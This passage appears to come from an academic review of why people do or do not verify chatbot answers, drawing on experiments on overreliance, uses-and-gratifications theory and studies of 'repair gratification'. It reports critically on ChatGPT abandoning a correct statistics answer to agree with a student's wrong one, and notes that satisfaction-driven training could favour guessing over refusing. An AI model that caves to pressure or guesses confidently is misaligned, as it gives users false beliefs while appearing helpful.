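| | No AI | AI, plain answers | AI, first-person doubt on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Did their own internet search (self-report)** | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% |
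| **Gave the same answer as the AI** | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| **Gave the right answer** | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% |

People were randomly assigned to groups with or without the AI, so those in different groups presumably wanted the right answer equally. Yet seeing an AI answer cut the share of questions people searched on from more than 90% to about 20%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its plain answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without it.

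Effort is a weaker explanation for this than it seems. People with the plain AI answers spent longer on each question (2.13 minutes) than people without AI (1.57 minutes), perhaps because they were reading the answer and looking over its list of links. They searched less, but if they did so to finish sooner, it didn't work.

The expressions of doubt support the rule most clearly. Kim and colleagues placed them at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong, but people responded to them anyway. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own search for 34.1% of the answers with an expression of doubt and 23.0% of those without one. The impersonal wording had a weaker effect overall, and the differences between the group that saw it and the group that saw plain answers were not statistically significant.

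People's general beliefs about the system's trustworthiness hardly changed, averaging 3.90 out of 5 with plain answers and 3.86 with first-person doubt. Their confidence in its individual answers fell, as did their wish to use it. This matters for the claim that trust decides, because the $p$ in the rule concerns a single answer, and a questionnaire about trust in chatbots could miss most of its variation.

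The researchers also recorded clicks. In the three groups with AI, people said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on reading the linked sources, but they clicked on a link for only 31% to 35% of the questions. Some may have counted reading the titles of the links as reading the sources. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which tested a wider range of wordings, reports that people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% of those with "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase. With so few judgements, small differences between similar phrases mean little, but the difference between 4% and 96% is far too large to be due to chance.

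In everyday use, a chatbot is more often right than wrong, and its errors come without warning. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to this in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. They asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and to choose one SUV from each of five pairs by comparing the ratio of cargo space to length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, while others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which answered their questions directly. The tool was reliable for the first four pairs. The fifth pair included the Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool tended to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down.

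| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| **Time per decision** | 3.4 min | 1.6 min |
| **Right on the first four pairs** | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| **Right on the fifth pair** | 93% | 47% |
| **Rating of the experience (out of 5)** | 3.10 | 4.41 |

Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked only one question about the last pair, and 23 of those 30 accepted a wrong answer. Another 11 asked at least four questions. All 11 got accurate figures and chose correctly, but not because they had become suspicious. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about that vehicle or measurement again. People rated the AI tool about as reliable as the search engine, even though it had just misled many of them.

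In a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers used the still older GPT-3 because they could see the probability it had assigned to each piece of text. They coloured a number red if that probability was 50% or less. On the difficult pair, 26% of the group without colours chose correctly, compared with 53% of the group that saw the red warnings and 58% of the group that also saw the more probable numbers in green.

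The colours also led people to put more effort where it was needed. Among people who saw them and began with a single question covering the whole comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on an easy pair, and 15 of 31 did on the difficult one. Asking the same tool again isn't strictly checking, but it helped here because Spatharioti and colleagues had given the model the true measurements for every question after the first. Without those measurements, an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake.

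The experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Copilot as it was in July 2023, all of which made many errors that current chatbots would avoid. They are therefore poor evidence of how often people end up with a wrong answer today. They are better evidence of what people do when a chatbot gives them one, although many people in 2023 had used chatbots for only a few months and may have become more or less careful since.

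The participants were also paid online workers who had little to lose, since choosing the wrong SUV had no practical consequences for them. Under the rule, almost nobody checks when $L$ is close to zero, so the experiments may underestimate how much people check a dose they are about to take. Neither team varied people's motives, so their results show that checking can change a great deal while the motive stays the same, but not that a different motive would have made no difference.

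### Calibrated trust and AI literacy

Under the rule, a person's trust is calibrated when $p$ matches the chatbot's actual error rate. The voting test illustrates how hard calibration is. Bot Mutiny reports that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four, and ChatGPT's one in ten.

Suppose the county website is down and the voter can only check by phoning the election office and waiting for an hour. Phoning is then worthwhile only if the chance of a harmful error is above 20%. For simplicity, this example treats every wrong or outdated answer as harmful. A voter who knows that the average error rate is 14% will not phone, which is the right decision if they used ChatGPT but the wrong one if they used Claude or Copilot. To choose well, the voter would need to know the error rate for the particular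 chatbot they used.

Araujo describes calibration as a process that happens over time, and notes that much of the research assumes an operator who uses one tool for one goal, often at work. That operator gets feedback because a faulty tool spoils the job. Someone who asks a chatbot about a cake recipe and then a tax form gets much less feedback, because they will notice if the cake fails to rise but may not learn of a mistake on the form for a year.

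Another possible predictor is AI literacy, meaning a person's understanding of what AI systems can do and skill in using them. It could encourage checking by raising $p$, since people who know how a language model produces text have more reason to doubt it. It could also lower $c$, since they may find a good source faster. But it could discourage checking if people think they can spot errors just by reading the answer. Araujo cites research in which the effect of AI literacy on people's satisfaction with chatbots depended on what they used them for. This slightly supports the motive view, though being satisfied with a chatbot is different from checking its answers.

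### Perceived threat and the ability to cope

Protection motivation theory, which Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 to explain how people respond to health warnings, includes many of the same factors. According to the theory, people appraise the threat (how bad it is, how likely it is to affect them, and what they gain by ignoring it) and their ability to cope (whether the protective action works, whether they can do it, and what its drawbacks are). Together, these appraisals produce their motivation to protect themselves.

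Du applied this in a survey of students in China who used AI-generated content for learning. The students rated three statements for each factor on a five-point scale. The table gives each factor's path coefficient for protection motivation. The last column, which is not part of Du's analysis, matches each factor to the decision rule.

| Factor | What students agreed or disagreed with | Coefficient | Closest part of the rule |
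|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | Inaccurate content could seriously harm their work | 0.19 | $L$ |
| **Vulnerability** | They might mistakenly trust incorrect content | 0.17 | $p$ |
| **Rewards of not checking** | Skipping verification saves time and effort | −0.21 | $c$ |
| **Response efficacy** | Verification helps to find errors | 0.24 | How well a check works |
| **Self-efficacy** | They are able to verify content | 0.22 | $c$, and how well a check works |
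| **Response cost** | Verification takes too much time and effort | −0.18 | $c$ |

Protection motivation in turn predicted the intention to verify, with a coefficient of 0.52. The indirect effect of response cost is therefore −0.18 × 0.52, or about −0.09. A student who finds verification one standard deviation more burdensome than another would score about 0.08 points lower on intention, out of 5, which is a small difference for a factor that is supposed to be decisive. The indirect effects of the other factors are similar in size, between 0.09 and 0.12, whether positive or negative.

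The coefficients for all six factors have the signs the rule predicts. The largest is for the belief that verification works, which the simple rule leaves out because it assumes that checking always resolves the question. The average scores also fit the idea that convenience matters. Students agreed most strongly that skipping verification saves time and effort (3.82) and least strongly that they intended to verify (3.21).

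Du's main model adds the effects of severity and vulnerability, whereas the rule multiplies $p$ by $L$. The difference matters because someone who sees no chance of an error has no reason to check, however serious an error would be. A second analysis in the same study found three combinations of beliefs that went with a strong intention to verify. All three included the belief that verification works, and severity and vulnerability were each part of two, but no single belief was necessary.

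Nobody observed whether the students acted on their intentions. Given the gap between reported source use and recorded clicks in Kim and colleagues' experiment, an intention to verify probably overstates actual checking by a good deal. The coefficient of 0.52 may also partly reflect the wording of the survey. One statement about protection motivation refers to being motivated to use AI content cautiously, and one about intention refers to being willing to check whether it is reliable, which is nearly the same thing. Every question was about learning, so the survey can't show whether the same beliefs matter as much to someone using a chatbot for fun.

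### When not checking is sensible

Not checking an answer is a good decision when the answer is very likely to be right and an error would do little harm, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. The word "overreliance" makes accepting that wrong answer sound like a mistake in judgement, and experimenters who plant errors can easily make a sensible habit look foolish.

Kim and colleagues' AI was wrong half the time, for example, which makes relying on it look worse than it would be with a better system. Their results can be used to estimate when the AI would start to help. Let $r$ be the share of questions that the AI gets right. The average accuracy of people with plain AI answers and of people without AI would then be

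$$88.5r + 33.0(1 - r) \quad \text{and} \quad 77.9r + 64.7(1 - r)$$

These are equal when $r$ is about 75%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people with it would get about 83% of the questions right and people without it 77%, even if those with it still checked as rarely as they did in the experiment. Similarly, when Spatharioti and colleagues' AI tool was reliable, its users were as accurate as people with a search engine and took about half the time.

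Recent chatbots can also do better than the sources people would check them against. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The chatbots mostly disputed false stories spread by foreign states, and exposed users to uncorrected falsehoods less than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than either.

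This challenges the assumption that people are wrong not to check answers they trust, but it doesn't count against the prediction that they won't check them. The defence also depends on people saving their checks for questions like the voter's, so it doesn't cover someone who has got so used to good answers that they no longer distinguish between a registration deadline and a date in a costume drama.

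### When checking misleads

The simple rule also assumes that a check can only help. To drop that assumption, let $d$ be the chance that a check corrects a wrong belief and $m$ the chance that it talks a person out of a right one. A check is then worthwhile when

$$L \times [\,p\,d - (1 - p)\,m\,] > c$$

For a voter who consults an official website, $d$ is close to 1 and $m$ is close to 0, so the result is almost the same as before. The result can be very different for other kinds of checks.

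*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people judged whether recent news articles were true. Professional fact-checkers supplied the correct verdicts. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online raised the share of false or misleading articles that they rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about 19%. In the other experiments, including one on articles that were by then several months old and one on articles about COVID-19, the share rose by 6.6 to 10.7 points.

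In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched online, and then judged it again. Of those who first called a false article false, 17.6% switched to calling it true. Of those who first believed it, only 5.8% switched to calling it false. If $m$ is 0.176 and $d$ is 0.058, the expression in brackets is negative unless $p$ is above about 75%. With checks this unreliable, people would do better to keep their first opinion unless they were fairly sure it was wrong, even if searching took no time.

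These figures apply only to false articles, and people don't know in advance which articles those are. Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment. So searching seems to have made people more willing to believe what they had read, rather than better at telling true from false.

In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded people's Google results with a browser plug-in. The increase in belief appeared among people whose results included a good share of unreliable news sites, not among those who saw only very reliable ones. When people searched by pasting in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For a headline containing the phrase "engineered famine", searches with "famine" alone returned no unreliable sites, but 63%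 of those with "engineered famine" did. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline or address, so skill seems to affect how well a check works as well as how much effort it takes.

A chatbot user who pastes a doubtful sentence into a search engine runs a similar risk. A search for "Norway women vote 1907" would probably find accurate pages about the limited vote that some women got that year, and a hurried analyst could take them as confirmation. But the risk should be smaller for most factual questions than it was for these articles, because a network of websites doesn't usually repeat a chatbot's mistake. The experiments also date from around 2020 and 2021, before search engines put AI summaries above their results.

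Searching doesn't always increase belief in false claims, either. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching the internet, and the average score for the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers doubted the videos from the start, so some may have been looking for reasons to reject them. An analyst who pastes in a chatbot's answer, hoping to finish a report, is more likely to be looking for reasons to accept it.

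## The case that conversation changes the motives

On the third view, people may well use chatbots to satisfy needs, as uses and gratifications theory holds, but the theory's usual list of motives is a poor guide because researchers drew it up for media that don't respond to their users. Unlike a radio serial, which runs the same way whatever its listeners hope to get from it, a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just typed, and the user's next message depends on that reply. An analyst might open a chatbot to look up a date and, an hour later, be discussing whether to change jobs. A researcher who asked about the analyst's motive at the start would have recorded "information", which no longer describes most of the conversation.

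Palmgreen and Rayburn allowed for the gratifications people obtain to change their beliefs about a medium, the $b_i$ in the formula. On the third view, conversation can also change the values $e_i$. Under the motive view's rule, an analyst who values accuracy at 9 and is 60% sure of the answer makes a check that takes an effort of 2, because 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, which is more than 2. If an hour of pleasant conversation leaves the analyst mainly wanting company and valuing accuracy at 4, the product falls to 1.6 and the analyst doesn't check. Trust and effort haven't changed, but a researcher using the motive recorded at the start would wrongly predict a check.

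The case rests on four weaknesses in the list of motives: one conversation can serve several of them, they can shift during use, some rewards come from the exchange itself, and people are as satisfied by a wrong answer as by a right one if they don't notice the error.

### Several motives in one conversation

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, for *The Rise of AI Companions*. When they had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% picked companionship. But when they described their relationship with their chatbots in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 41.4% gave descriptions that fitted more than one category of use. Some also donated their chat histories, and emotional support appeared in about 80% of those from people who had named entertainment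 as their main reason.

Zhang and colleagues point out that some of the companionship in their data is role-play. Someone writing a romance with an invented detective, for example, may call the detective a partner because the story requires it. Character.AI also attracts people who want characters to talk to, so the overlap is probably smaller among people who use a general chatbot for facts.

The finding most weakens surveys that ask for a single main use, as Choudhury and Shamszare's did. Surveys that score each respondent on every motive allow for overlap, but the scores describe a person's use in general and can't show which motive was active when a particular answer arrived. In the student conversations behind *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, one person typed "yo chatgpt i am wildly unhappy", and students moved between coursework, job applications and personal troubles, sometimes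 in one session. The researchers gave each message only one label. They acknowledge that this undercounts emotion, because a student's unhappiness goes unrecorded if the message is mainly a request for code.

### Motives that shift during use

Eom and Renner interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years. One had created a character to help with learning a new healthcare job. Their daily conversations wandered away from work, and the user eventually started calling the character a friend. Another began by asking for things like a cookie recipe and ended up using several chatbots to cope with emotional strain.

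Other interviewees came to use chatbots less, or stopped. One used a therapeutic chat daily for six months to analyse social situations, then deleted it after learning to do this alone. Another talked to a companion less often, and less sexually, after getting married. So the interviews support the claim that motives change, but not the more familiar claim that practical use steadily turns into attachment. This evidence also depends on people's memories of why they began, in some cases years earlier.

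*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people in relationships with chatbots. Of these, 10.2% described relationships that had grown out of practical use, while 6.5% came from people who had deliberately looked for a companion. The paper concludes that AI companionship rarely begins intentionally. That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on comparing roughly 154 posts with 98, and most posts fell into neither group. A language model sorted the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with a second model's.

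Nearly everyone in that community, and everyone Eom and Renner interviewed, had come to use a chatbot as a companion. Researchers would have to start with people who ask a chatbot for a recipe or a date to find out how often such requests lead to companionship.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) starts from a much broader group, about 4.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot. Only 2.9% were what Anthropic calls affective, meaning people sought things like personal advice, counselling or companionship. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. In longer conversations, coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship, though Anthropic doesn't say how often. These conversations were personal from the start, so they are little evidence about someone who only wants to look up a date. Anthropic also didn't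 follow individual users, so it would have missed a change as gradual as the healthcare worker's.

Xu and Li did follow the same people over time. For *A tool or a social being?* (2024), they surveyed 354 users of AI voice assistants twice over two months. They distinguished functional use, such as giving commands and looking things up, from relational use, such as small talk and confiding in the assistant. They then estimated how well each kind of use in the first survey predicted each kind in the second. Leaving out the other factors they measured, the model looks like this:

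$$F_2 = \alpha F_1 + \beta R_1 \qquad\qquad R_2 = \gamma R_1 + \delta F_1$$

$F$ is functional use, $R$ is relational use, and the numbers 1 and 2 refer to the two surveys. If practical use tends to grow into companionship, $\delta$ should be positive.

Functional use of the assistant led to less relational use later, because people who treated it as a tool disclosed less about themselves. Each kind of use led to more of the same kind later, and people who chatted with the assistant also went on to use it more for practical purposes.

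Joy, Sheehan and Ammari (2025) argue in *Beyond the Hype* that using an assistant as a tool and as a companion partly exclude each other. They interviewed nine early buyers of AI gadgets and subscription services, all men, and found that when a product failed at practical tasks, its owner had little chance to form a relationship with it. A product may therefore have to work as a tool before people want it as a companion, even if using it only as a tool makes them less likely to want that.

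Voice assistants may be a poor guide to chatbots, because someone asking ChatGPT about a sore knee or a job application has more occasion to confide in it than someone setting a kitchen timer has to confide in a voice assistant. Still, Xu and Li's results are the best evidence on whether practical users' motives change, and they suggest that most people who come for information go on wanting information. The third view may apply better to people who come for company and then start asking factual questions. They would report a social motive while also relying on the chatbot for facts. Whether the relationship makes them more likely to believe those facts is a separate question.

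### Rewards that a technology creates

In *Uses and Grats 2.0* (2013), Sundar and Limperos observed that researchers kept finding almost the same gratifications for the internet as for older media. They blamed the questionnaires, which reused measures designed for older media and had categories, such as "information-seeking", that were too broad to capture anything particular to the new medium. Such a questionnaire doesn't distinguish an analyst who values getting the date of an event from one who values being able to ask "what about before that?" and get an immediate reply.

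Sundar and Limperos also proposed that a technology's affordances, meaning what it allows people to do, can shape needs and so create new gratifications. Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch had started with needs that people bring to a medium. After months of asking a chatbot follow-up questions, for example, a person may get impatient with any page that can't answer them. The chatbot would then have created a new want. It would also have made checking its answers feel like more work, because checking usually means going to that kind of page.

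Eom and Renner apply a similar idea to companion chatbots. One of their interviewees had lost a loved one, and their chatbot had stored details about that person. The interviewee found it comforting when the chatbot mentioned the person, and felt less alone in keeping the memory. The software does this by feeding saved text back to the model, but the interviewee experienced it as part of a relationship. Eom and Renner argue that such experiences build up as the shared history gets longer.

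### Repair gratification

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, by Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues, proposes a gratification that depends on something going wrong. In one example, a student asks for the average of some scores and ChatGPT gives 11. The student asks whether it should be 12.167. ChatGPT apologises and agrees, and the student moves on to the next question.

When a student challenges a wrong number from ChatGPT and gets the right one, the student has the same information as if ChatGPT had been right the first time. Ammari and colleagues argue that the student also gains satisfaction from having the exchange put right, which they call repair gratification. They distinguish it from the usefulness of the correction and from the social reward of dealing with a chatbot that accepts blame. A television programme can't provide this satisfaction, because a viewer who objects gets no response.

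The idea came from records of real use. Thirty-six undergraduates at a public university in the north-eastern United States donated their full ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to January 2024, for $10 each. Two researchers read 1,882 of the 10,536 messages and defined 42 types of message, such as writing code, expressing frustration, or apologising. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then labelled all the messages.

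The researchers counted each type of message for each student in each week and used the counts to predict how many interactions the student would have with ChatGPT the following week. With the counts in standard deviations, part of the equation is:

$$\text{use next week} = \dots + 30.75 \times \text{apologies} + 17.52 \times \text{theory application} - 9.37 \times \text{inconsistent answers} + \dots$$

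All else being equal, the model predicts about 31 more interactions the week after a student-week in which ChatGPT apologised one standard deviation more. The next-largest positive coefficient was 17.52, for applying a theory or formula to a problem.

A second model estimated how soon students stopped using ChatGPT, and its results are hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that each step up in a behaviour was associated with half the risk of stopping at any given time, and a ratio of 0.01 means one hundredth of the risk.

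| Type of message | Effect on next week's use | Hazard ratio for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT apologises** | 30.75 | Not significant |
| **Student applies a theory** | 17.52 | 0.02 |
| **Student has writing edited** | 9.15 | Not significant |
| **ChatGPT gives a wrong or inconsistent answer** | −9.37 | 0.01 |
| **ChatGPT states a limitation** | −12.03 | 0.03 |
| **Student rephrases or corrects a prompt** | −12.62 | Not significant |

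### How well the evidence holds up

The apology coefficient is suspiciously large. The model's reported error and fit imply that weekly use had a standard deviation of about 35 interactions, so a one-unit increase in apologies would raise use by nearly one standard deviation. Apologies, frustration and rephrased prompts presumably often occur in the same conversations. When predictors are correlated, a regression can give one of them a large positive coefficient and the others large negative ones, and a small change in the data can alter them all. The coefficient also describes an unusual week, with many apologies but no more frustration or rephrasing than average.

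A heavy assignment could produce the same pattern without any repair gratification. A student with a heavy assignment asks more questions, gets more wrong answers and more apologies, and is still working on it the next week. Ammari and colleagues accept that predicting one week from the week before doesn't rule this out.

Another problem is that two of the labels overlap. The researchers list "You are correct, I apologize for the mistake earlier" as an example of an apology, but the same words also open one of their examples of an inconsistent answer. The apology label has the largest positive coefficient in the model and the inconsistency label has a negative one, so GPT-4o's choice between them matters a lot. Its agreement with the human coders was lowest for ChatGPT's own messages, at 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

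An apology also doesn't mean that ChatGPT has fixed anything, yet the count treats all apologies alike. In one debugging conversation of 91 turns, ChatGPT apologised 15 times without finding a fix, and the student gave up. In another conversation, a student kept insisting on the wrong answer to a statistics question. ChatGPT had chosen the right answer at first, but it apologised, changed its answer more than once, and finally settled on the student's choice. For someone trying to learn the answer, this is worse than no apology, because it would confirm a false belief while appearing to correct a mistake.

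The hazard ratios are even weaker evidence. The researchers used 23 factors to explain when 36 students stopped, which is about one and a half students per factor. A common rule of thumb is at least ten. With so few students, a model can fit chance patterns in the data almost perfectly, and ratios as extreme as 0.01 are a typical sign of this.

The model also treats a student's last donated message as the point when they stopped using ChatGPT, although some students presumably kept using it afterward. Each history ends when the student donated it, so its length depends a good deal on when the student first tried ChatGPT.

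The strangest result is that students who got inconsistent answers used the chatbot less the next week but were much less likely to stop using it. Ammari and colleagues explain this with expectancy violations theory, which concerns how people react when someone behaves unexpectedly. In their account, a surprising error puts students off for a while but also draws their attention to the chatbot, so they stay and test it. One student did spend 141 turns giving ChatGPT R commands, many of them deliberately faulty, to see which ones it would accept.

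Another explanation is that students with longer histories had more time to run into errors, and more time for everything else. All seven significant hazard ratios were between 0.01 and 0.03, including those for writing emails, answering multiple-choice questions, and being told that ChatGPT couldn't do something. These events have little in common except that they accumulate the longer someone uses ChatGPT.

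Finally, the researchers never asked the students what they had found satisfying, although that would have been the obvious test for a theory that relies on people's own reports. They instead inferred repair gratification because apologies predicted use better than successful tasks did. The conversations show that students challenge wrong answers and often carry on afterwards, but not that they carry on because of the apology.

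### Satisfied with a wrong answer

A user can enjoy getting an error corrected only after noticing it. If nobody notices the error, the commuter is as pleased with the answer 1907 as with 1913, and would give both the same score on a questionnaire about gratifications obtained.

Newspapers have always been able to leave readers satisfied but misinformed, so this weakness in the theory is older than chatbots. It did little harm when researchers wanted to explain why people chose a newspaper, but it becomes serious when they treat satisfaction as a sign that people are getting good answers.

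Suppose people are satisfied with every answer unless they notice an error in it. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are wrong and $q$ the chance that a person notices an error. The chance that a satisfying answer is wrong is then

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

If 14% of answers are wrong and people are satisfied unless they notice an error, the value of their satisfaction as evidence depends on how many errors they notice. If they notice one in ten, as they might with dates, 12.8% of the answers that satisfy them are wrong, so their satisfaction is almost no evidence that an answer is correct. If they notice nine in ten, as they might with code that they run straight away, the figure is 1.6%, and their satisfaction is much better evidence.

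In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones, and least satisfied when the AI declined to answer. Mistaking made-up answers for genuine ones did not fully explain why people preferred them to refusals. The researchers suggest that a person may realise an answer could be wrong and still like having something definite.

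Here the more satisfying response is also the more dangerous one, because a refusal can't give anyone a false belief. The student data loosely fit this pattern, since ChatGPT's stated limitations predicted a somewhat larger drop in use than its inconsistent answers did. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), which tests automated ways of grading conversations, also reports that the percentage of factually correct sentences was a poor indicator of users' overall satisfaction. A company that trained a chatbot purely to satisfy people would therefore have a reason to let it guess rather than refuse.

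### Whether the list can simply grow

Defenders of the theory can reply that researchers should add whatever the theory is missing. None of its five assumptions limits the number of motives. Sundar and Limperos followed their criticism with a sample of new gratifications and possible ways to measure them. Eom and Renner also offer their revisions as additions to the theory. Much of what their interviewees described, such as emotional release and self-expression, was already on researchers' lists. A social motive that grows during a conversation is still a social motive, and researchers can measure it more than once.

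That answers the first two weaknesses fairly well. It doesn't help with the fourth, because an extra motive won't make people notice an error they have missed.

The answer is also less convincing for rewards like repair gratification. If researchers add a motive whenever they find behaviour the old list didn't predict, the list will predict little about new behaviour, even though it fits everything they have already seen. If students had used ChatGPT less after an apology, the researchers could have explained that too, by saying the error had disrupted a gratification.

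The meaning of repair gratification has already begun to broaden. Ammari and colleagues use it for the gratification students get when ChatGPT admits a mistake, and they found that students' rephrasing of prompts predicted less use. Joy and colleagues, who include Ammari, list "conversational repair" as a fifth category of gratification and describe it as users persisting through breakdowns by adapting their prompts. If one category covers both ChatGPT's admissions and users' rephrasing, it can explain either a rise or a fall in use.

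A new motive would be more useful if researchers defined it first and then tested it on new people. To test repair gratification, they could have a chatbot make an obvious mistake with every participant and, once the participant objects, randomly give either a plain correction or the same correction with an apology. If repair gratification exists separately from the value of the right answer, people who get the apology should report more satisfaction and come back more often. Ammari and colleagues' definition doesn't predict whether those people will check the next answer more, because they have just seen an error, or less, because the exchange ended well. Researchers would need to choose one of these predictions before running the experiment.

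## Do people who want information check it more?

If motives determine how people treat a chatbot's answers, people with a stronger information motive should check a larger share of them. Researchers first tested this or a similar idea on news. The four main news studies used data from before ChatGPT's release and don't cover chatbots. Their results conflict.

### A news quiz

The most direct test is in Bucy, Prettyman and Amazeen's *What Prompts Suspicions About Information Integrity?* (2024). In the summer of 2017, they gave 715 American adults a ten-question quiz based on real and made-up news stories. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and earned $1.25 each. The researchers invited them to see whether they could tell fake news from real news, set no time limit, and told them they could search the web if they liked.

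Of the 715 people, 271 (37.9%) said they had searched and 444 said they hadn't. The searchers got 6.60 questions right on average, compared with 4.47 for everyone else.

The survey also measured people's motives for following the news. Searchers averaged 5.41 on the information motive and non-searchers 5.19. Whether a gap of 0.22 is large depends on how much people's scores vary anyway. The standard deviations were 0.91 for searchers and 1.09 for non-searchers. Combining them gives a typical spread $s$, and dividing the gap by $s$ gives the effect size $d$:

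$$s = \sqrt{\frac{270 \times 0.91^2 + 443 \times 1.09^2}{713}} \approx 1.03 \qquad\qquad d = \frac{5.41 - 5.19}{1.03} \approx 0.21$$

By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the chance that a random searcher has a stronger information motive than a random non-searcher is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.15) \approx 0.56$$

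where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. So if one met a searcher and a non-searcher and guessed that the one with the stronger information motive had searched, one would be right about 56% of the time. Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time.

On the same assumptions, about 43% of people one standard deviation above the average on the information motive would search, compared with about 33% of people one standard deviation below it. That difference of ten percentage points is large enough to matter, but most people with a strong information motive still wouldn't search. The estimate is also imprecise. With a sample of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.37.

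Searchers averaged 3.93 on the entertainment motive and non-searchers 4.11, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The effect size, calculated from the reported test statistic, is about −0.13. This is in the direction the motive view predicts and not much smaller than the effect for information, so the study doesn't show that only one of the two motives matters.

The same calculation can be done for other traits that Bucy and colleagues measured.

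| | Searchers | Non-searchers | Effect size | Chance that a random searcher scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge of how news organisations work (out of 10)** | 7.91 | 7.14 | 0.40 | 61% |
| **Active news use** | 5.47 | 5.14 | 0.33 | 59% |
| **Age** | 41.1 | 37.0 | 0.32 | 59% |
| **Information motive** | 5.41 | 5.19 | 0.21 | 56% |
| **Seeing fake news as a threat** | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.03 | 51% |
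| **Entertainment motive** | 3.93 | 4.11 | −0.13 | 46% |

News knowledge separates the two groups almost twice as well as the information motive. But Bucy and colleagues compared one trait at a time, and people who follow the news closely presumably both know more about it and want more strongly to stay informed, so the information motive might predict nothing once knowledge is taken into account. Knowledge could also lead people to search regardless of that motive, because someone who knows where to look can check a story with less effort.

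Participants also wrote down what they had been thinking during the quiz. More than a third of non-searchers' comments questioned whether the stories were true or plausible, compared with 19.4% of searchers' comments, so many people doubted a story without searching. Bucy and colleagues suggest that non-searchers may be more comfortable with uncertainty or may be protecting themselves from overload. A simpler possibility is that searchers had settled their doubts by the time they wrote.

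In the comments, people with a strong entertainment motive mentioned searching more often than people with a strong information motive did, which is the opposite of what the comparison of averages suggests. This comparison is cruder, because anyone who scored high on both motives could count in both groups.

There are other reasons for caution. The researchers relied on people's answers to one question to identify who had searched. The quiz also gave people a reason to search that was unrelated to why they follow the news. One participant wrote, "I wanted to get the answer right." The quiz came early in the survey, so people probably rated their motives after it, and looking up several news stories may have made them more interested in information than usual.

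### Contrary results from South Korea, India and Nigeria

Choi and Lim (2019), in *Determinant and Consequence of Online News Authorship Verification*, found something close to the reverse. In August 2014 they surveyed 1,000 South Koreans who got news from portals such as Naver, which carry articles from hundreds of publishers. About a third said they often or always checked which journalist or organisation an article came from, and another third said they rarely or never did.

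In Choi and Lim's statistical model, the entertainment motive increased this kind of checking (0.502) and habit reduced it (−0.516). They expected the information motive to affect checking, because earlier research had linked the two, but they report no significant effect and give no coefficient. They suggest that people may read political news for fun, and entertainment news for information. One of the two items they used to measure the entertainment motive was about wanting "exciting and provocative news stories", and readers who enjoy political disputes may well want to know which newspaper started them.

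The result for habit is easier to reconcile with the theory because it fits Rubin's distinction between instrumental and ritualized use. It suggests that an analyst who has used ChatGPT to look up dates two hundred times might check its answers less than we would expect from the information motive alone.

But reading a byline is at most a first step towards checking a story against another source. The coefficients may also be unreliable. In the same model, the direct effect of the combined motives on trust in the press is 1.25. A standardised coefficient above 1 is possible, but it usually means that some predictors overlap heavily. As with the student data on ChatGPT's apologies, such overlap can produce large effects of opposite sign, like those for entertainment and habit.

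Sampat and Raj (2022), in *Fake or real news?*, surveyed 221 social media users in India to find out why people authenticate news before sharing it or share it instantly. Agreeableness (consideration for others) and conscientiousness (being careful and organised) were associated with authenticating news. Passing time, socialising and wanting to share information were associated with sharing it instantly. Information seeking was one of the five motives they tested, but their abstract doesn't link it to either behaviour.

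This is weaker evidence against the motive view than it looks. Sampat and Raj surveyed 221 people, which gave them only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the American quiz (equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10). But they did detect effects of personality, which may mean that being a careful person matters more than wanting to know things.

Apuke and Omar, in *Fake news and COVID-19*, report the result that fits the motive view least well. They surveyed 385 social media users in Nigeria between February and May 2020 and found that information seeking predicted sharing false news about the pandemic (coefficient 0.24). Altruism was the strongest predictor (0.44), and entertainment had almost no effect (0.01).

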